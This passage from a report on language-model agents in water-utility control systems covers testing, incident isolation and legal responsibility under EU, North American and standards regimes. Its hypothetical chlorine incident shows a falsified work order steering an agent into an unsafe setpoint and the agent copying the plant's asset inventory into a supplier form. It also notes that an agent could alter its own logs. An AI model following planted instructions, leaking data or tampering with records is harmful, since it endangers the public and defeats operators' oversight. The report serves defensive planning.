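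Engineers can learn more by changing one part of the system at a time. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* recommends keeping the simulated plant, the disturbance and the scoring fixed while comparing two versions of an agent. If the waterworks replaced both the model and the digital twin at once and unsafe approvals doubled, its engineers would not know which change to reverse.

A provider may also change a model without announcing it. To detect this, the utility could ask a test copy of the agent, with no connection to the plant, the same 20 questions every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. Answers vary somewhat even when nothing has changed, so one odd answer is weak evidence of a change. A sudden shift in several answers would be a reason to suspend proposals and run the full tests.

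The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping earlier versions so that an operator can return to one that behaved well. With an outside provider, this works only while the provider still offers the old model. The waterworks can always keep the old instructions, tool definitions and gate settings, but pairing them with a new model creates another untested combination.

### Isolating the agent during an incident

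Suppose an operator notices that the agent has proposed the lowest permitted setpoint three times, each time after reading the same work order. The cause could be an attack or a model error, and the operator doesn't need to know which before acting. CISA advises plants to add both possibilities to their existing incident plans. The plan at the waterworks could be as follows.

1. The operator stops using the agent's proposals, checks the setpoint in the PLC against the last one a person approved, and tests a water sample by hand.
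2. IT staff cancel the agent's credentials and block its network connections, including those to the model provider and to other agents. Doing both matters because a stolen credential may still work from another machine.
3. They copy the logs, the agent's saved notes and the suspicious work order to storage that the agent cannot reach, before anyone restarts or cleans the system.
4. Engineers review everything the agent wrote since it first read the work order. This includes draft work orders, messages to the purchasing agent and any setpoints that operators accepted.
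5. If the agent sent out passwords or plant data, the utility replaces the passwords and works out what the recipient could do with the rest.
6. After the repair, engineers add the incident to the simulator tests and return the agent to a read-only trial.

The first step comes before the investigation because the wrong amount of chlorine may already be in the water. The PLC and the hard-wired cut-off must keep running throughout, so the switch that isolates the agent should affect neither of them. Staff can check this on the spare PLC in the second stage of testing, and practise using the switch during the monthly shift without the agent.

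The utility's own records matter most if it has a zero-retention agreement, because the provider may have no copy of the queries. An agent with write access to those records could have altered them. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends holding any request to delete logs, even one that looks routine, until a person has reviewed it.

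## Settling responsibility in contracts, standards and law

The waterworks can use its records to trace how a wrong setpoint reached the PLC, but contracts and law determine who is responsible. Besides the utility that owns the plant, four organisations may be involved. An equipment supplier sells the control system and perhaps the agent, an integrator connects the agent to the plant's data and tools, a cloud host runs the software, and a model provider supplies the language model. One organisation may have several of these roles. For example, a utility that runs an open-weight model on its own server is also the host.

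### One wrong setpoint and five organisations

Suppose that before a quiet holiday weekend, someone uses the contractor's login to write in a work order that the new chlorine sensor reads 20% low. The agent proposes lowering the chlorine setpoint from 0.8 to 0.64 milligrams per litre. The gate approves the change because its digital twin is set up with a travel time of 24 hours to the farthest tap, and an operator types the new value into SCADA. The water takes 36 hours and arrives with 0.23 milligrams per litre instead of the required 0.25, and several people fall ill. While ordering a spare sensor, the agent also copies the plant's asset inventory into the comments field of a supplier's order form.

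Investigators find that the model provider had switched the product to a newer model ten days earlier. The old model always requested a hand-tested sample before using a contractor's correction, but the new one did not.

| Organisation | What it could have done | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Tested the water by hand before changing the setpoint | Its operators relied on the agent to ask for a test |
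| Equipment supplier | Blocked setpoint proposals based on a work order | It left permissions to the customer |
| Integrator | Set the twin to simulate a holiday weekend | Its contract described only an ordinary day |
| Cloud host | Kept the full text that the model received | Its standard plan deleted logs after seven days |
| Model provider | Announced the new model in advance | Its terms did not require notice |

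Responsibility for requiring a hand test overlapped, since the utility, the supplier and the integrator could each have made it compulsory and each could assume that another had done so. Nobody was required to retest the agent after the model changed, because the provider did not announce the change and the integrator's work had ended at handover. Nobody was required to keep the model's full input either, so investigators cannot tell whether the work order contained a hidden instruction as well as the false statement.

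The utility would probably have to answer to its customers and the water regulator first, because it supplies the water. It could then try to recover its losses from the others. They might reply that an operator approved the setpoint, or that a shortfall of 0.02 milligrams did not cause the illness. The utility can also ask the company that received the leaked inventory to delete it, but may have no right to insist unless their contract covers confidentiality.

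Under a new EU product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence, and no contract, including the utility's, can take that right away. The injured people would still have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect harmed them.

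### What the two official guides ask for

Two official guides, both voluntary, deal with these questions. CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies wrote the December 2025 principles for AI in OT. The agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, Cisco and several security companies also contributed. The guide is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and covers machine learning, language models and agents. Its advice on network connections and its warning about safety decisions apply directly to the waterworks.

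Six of the same agencies, from five countries, published the guide *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. It covers agents built on language models in office IT and refers readers with OT systems to the December principles. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote the design advice mainly for developers, and the deployment and operation advice for vendors and operators.

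Both guides recommend detailed logs, human oversight and a safe way for the system to fail. They also ask organisations to settle responsibility in advance. CISA wants owners to agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator or managed service provider, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. The May guide recommends defining "legal accountability and risk ownership" in the organisation's policies. Neither guide specifies which party should carry which risk. CISA writes that "humans are responsible for functional safety", but this doesn't establish which organisation is responsible in the chlorine incident, where the people involved work for five of them.

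The guides differ on how much an agent should do. The May guide advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which arguably excludes proposing a chlorine setpoint. The December guide allows AI to influence control if the plant takes precautions and keeps a person involved. The waterworks could therefore follow the December guide and still go beyond what the May guide advises.

The May guide also explains why blame can be hard to assign. In its example, several agents share the work of approving payments or updating records. When something goes wrong, nobody can easily identify the cause, because each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented. The agencies recommend CAST (Causal Analysis using System Theory), a method for investigating causes across the whole system. At the waterworks, investigators using CAST would examine the unannounced model change,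 the twin's 24-hour assumption and the operators' habits together. Their findings would help the utility prevent a repeat, but would not determine how much each party should pay.

Neither guide sets an acceptable attack success rate, a notice period for model changes or a minimum time for keeping logs, so the utility has to put its own figures into its contracts.

### Turning the advice into contract terms

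Most of the questions below come from CISA's advice on dealing with OT vendors and cloud companies. The last column describes what a utility can usually expect if it buys directly from a large API provider.

| Question | What to ask for | Usual offer from a large API provider |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the model run? | Named companies and regions for both storage and processing | A choice of regions, sometimes for storage only |
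| Does anyone train on the data? | A ban that covers the supplier, host and model provider | No training by default for business customers |
| Who announces model changes? | A fixed version and 90 days' notice | Published retirement dates, and fixed versions of some models |
| Who reports faults? | Prompt notice of unsafe advice or actions | Public notices and test results |
| Can the utility audit the service? | Test results, relevant logs and help with investigations | Reports from outside auditors, seldom an inspection |
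| Does it work offline? | Operation on site without the supplier's cloud | No, so the utility would need a local model |
| Can operators turn the AI off? | A switch that leaves ordinary controls working | The customer can stop sending queries |

The 90 days are an example. They would leave time for a 75-day read-only trial of the new model.

The clause on faults should go further than ordinary software contracts, which typically cover security vulnerabilities. CISA recommends that an AI vendor also tell customers when it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Under such a clause, if a supplier learned at another plant that its agent accepted contractors' corrections without testing them, it would have to warn the waterworks.

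The last two questions matter most for equipment with AI built in. CISA advises owners to specify when AI features can be turned on or off and to let the operator control this. The utility should also check that switching these features off will not end the supplier's support for the rest of the control system.

The contract term that large API providers most visibly negotiate is data retention. They approve some customers for zero retention or make exceptions to their usual retention periods. Customers normally choose a region or a fixed model version from a list rather than negotiating it. Big buyers may get other concessions in private contracts.

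Compensation is harder to obtain. Standard terms for online software commonly limit the provider's liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. If the waterworks spent $7,569 a year on Claude Opus 5.5 under such terms, it could recover at most about that amount from the provider, however much the incident cost.

The utility may do better with the equipment supplier or integrator, for whom the sale is worth more. It could ask one company to take responsibility for the whole system, including the model, and to carry insurance for it. That company would probably charge more. If it refused to cover the model at any price, the utility would at least learn that before it put the agent into use.

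CISA recommends that cloud contracts set out who handles AI security, incident response and audits. The waterworks' contract should also require the model's full input to be kept long enough to investigate a slow problem. Seven days would be too short if nobody noticed a drifting setpoint for a month.

### The EU's rules for critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which can include AI used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Their providers will have to manage risks, document the system and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The detailed requirements for AI in industrial machinery will come through machinery law instead.

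The legislators gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

The waterworks' agent may not be high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) summarises the European Commission's draft guidelines, which set three conditions for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure. The AI must be meant for use as a safety component, its use must concern the infrastructure's operation, and the authorities must have designated the operator as a "critical entity". The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one waterworks but not at another.

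In the examples in the Commission's draft, an AI pressure sensor in a water network's monitoring system would be high-risk, but a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline would not, provided that separate safety systems keep working.

A chlorine agent falls somewhere between the two. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that AI qualifies as a safety component if it is intended to reduce risks to health or property, or if its failure can endanger them. The July amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as optimisation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The supplier could argue that the agent only optimises dosing, while the operator and the hard-wired device provide the protection. But the hard-wired device reacts only to too much chlorine, so an agent that proposes too little could still endanger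 health and count as a safety component. It is unclear whether the operator's approval changes this.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The consultation on the draft ended in June, before legislators adopted the final definition.

A system already in use before December 2027 will come under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. This gives suppliers a reason to install agents before the deadline. It is unclear whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which could cover a waterworks run by a town.

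#### When the utility becomes the provider

A buyer can take on the supplier's duties without intending to. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that this happens when a company puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses another AI system for a high-risk purpose. The waterworks might become the legal provider of a high-risk system if it bought an office assistant and connected it to the setpoint tool.

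The original provider would then have to supply technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. But the amended law removes this duty if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The utility should check the terms for such a clause before it connects anything, because the clause could leave it with a provider's duties but without the information to fulfil them.

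An equipment supplier that is the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with whoever supplies its AI model, covering information, technical access and other help. The exemption for free open-source tools does not cover general-purpose AI models, so a supplier that builds a high-risk agent on a downloaded model apparently needs an agreement with the model's developer, even if the two have had no contact.

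#### Duties that already apply

Organisations that provide or use AI in the EU must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whether or not the system is classed as high-risk. The July amendment softened this duty, so employers need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of understanding.

The NIS2 directive is more important for security. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as drinking water and energy, and takes effect through each country's own law. These organisations must manage cybersecurity risks, including those from their suppliers, and their management must approve and oversee the measures. After a significant incident, the organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification.

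NIS2 has no special rules for language-model agents, but a waterworks it covers would have to include the agent and its suppliers in its risk management. The waterworks' first warning about an incident should indicate whether it suspects a malicious act. To judge that after the chlorine incident, it would need the work order and the model's input within a day. A contract that gave the cloud host two weeks to supply its logs would deliver them too late.

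### North American grid rules and technical standards

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards bind the organisations that own or operate the main power grid in North America. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026) reports that the lessons FERC staff published from their 2026 audits include AI tools' access under CIP-004-7, an existing standard on personnel and access. An agent may therefore fall under the rules even though no standard mentions language models.

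NERC's dedicated cloud rules are still drafts. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) reports that NERC had adopted none of the new standards by August and that grid companies had no duties under them. A formal ballot was expected later in the year.

According to NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2023-09* (2025), the drafting team noted that some personnel requirements would be better placed in contracts when a grid company uses cloud services. That would give the cloud company a large say in what the grid company can check. According to Energy Central's opinion piece *NERC CIP*, one of the most important issues still to decide is what evidence a cloud provider will be able to supply.

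On 1 December, the US Department of Energy published a cloud security profile for the energy sector. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) describes it as entirely voluntary.

The NERC rules apply to a US water utility only if it also runs grid equipment that they cover. A 2018 federal law requires water utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess risks every five years, including risks to their automated systems. The law sets no specific requirements for AI agents.

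IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, could help the waterworks divide security duties. It sets separate requirements for plant owners, for companies that integrate or maintain systems, and for product suppliers. Following the standards is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The series has no separate role for a company that supplies a language model and keeps updating it, so the contract has to set that supplier's duties. A related problem, CISA notes, is that international AI standards are mostly designed for office IT.

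NIST's work in this area is also advisory. It published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025 and began an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026. Its documents could give the waterworks useful contract wording, but they do not oblige a supplier to accept it.

| Text | Status | Does it bind the waterworks? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, staff understanding of AI | In force | Yes, in the EU |
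| AI Act, high-risk duties for critical infrastructure | Adopted, starting 2 December 2027 | If it is a designated critical entity and the agent is a safety component |
| Commission guidelines on high-risk AI | Published as a draft in 2026 | No |
| NIS2 | In force through national laws | In the EU, if it is large enough or specially covered |
| Existing NERC standards | In force | Only if it runs covered grid equipment |
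| NERC cloud standards | Drafts, with none adopted by August 2026 | No |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary standard | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| The two joint guides, the energy cloud profile and NIST's AI work | Advice, partly in draft | No |

### Whether the rules should be stricter

The people who drink the water are not party to these contracts and cannot easily switch to another waterworks. The utility has little bargaining power against a large model provider and may choose a low price over security, as Mark Montgomery expects American utilities to do. Binding rules could give every plant a minimum level of protection that a small plant could not negotiate on its own. For example, if the provider had been required to announce model changes, the waterworks could have tested the new model before the holiday weekend.

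Opponents argue that existing rules are already too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems excessive and the July changes "more cosmetic than real". The legislators who passed those changes also acknowledged that compliance was more burdensome than they had expected. A small utility might give up a useful assistant that only explains alarms because it could not afford the paperwork.

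Rules can also make security worse. Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* argues that NERC's standards effectively prevent three uses of the cloud at many grid companies, although no requirement forbids them. As a result, the companies have fewer security services to choose from. This is an opinion piece, and the problem it describes comes from rules written before companies considered such uses, so it supports clearer rules at least as much as weaker ones.

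Stricter rules might also push staff towards unapproved tools. An engineer who must wait six months for an approved assistant may use a public one instead. The concern is plausible, but no one appears to have published measurements of how often this happens in plants or whether regulation makes it more common.

These objections apply most strongly to rules that treat every agent alike. Legislators could limit the strictest duties to agents that can propose or send commands to equipment, and require notice of model changes and records of each decision. An assistant that only searched manuals would face lighter rules, so the utility could approve it quickly and the engineer would have less reason to use a public tool.
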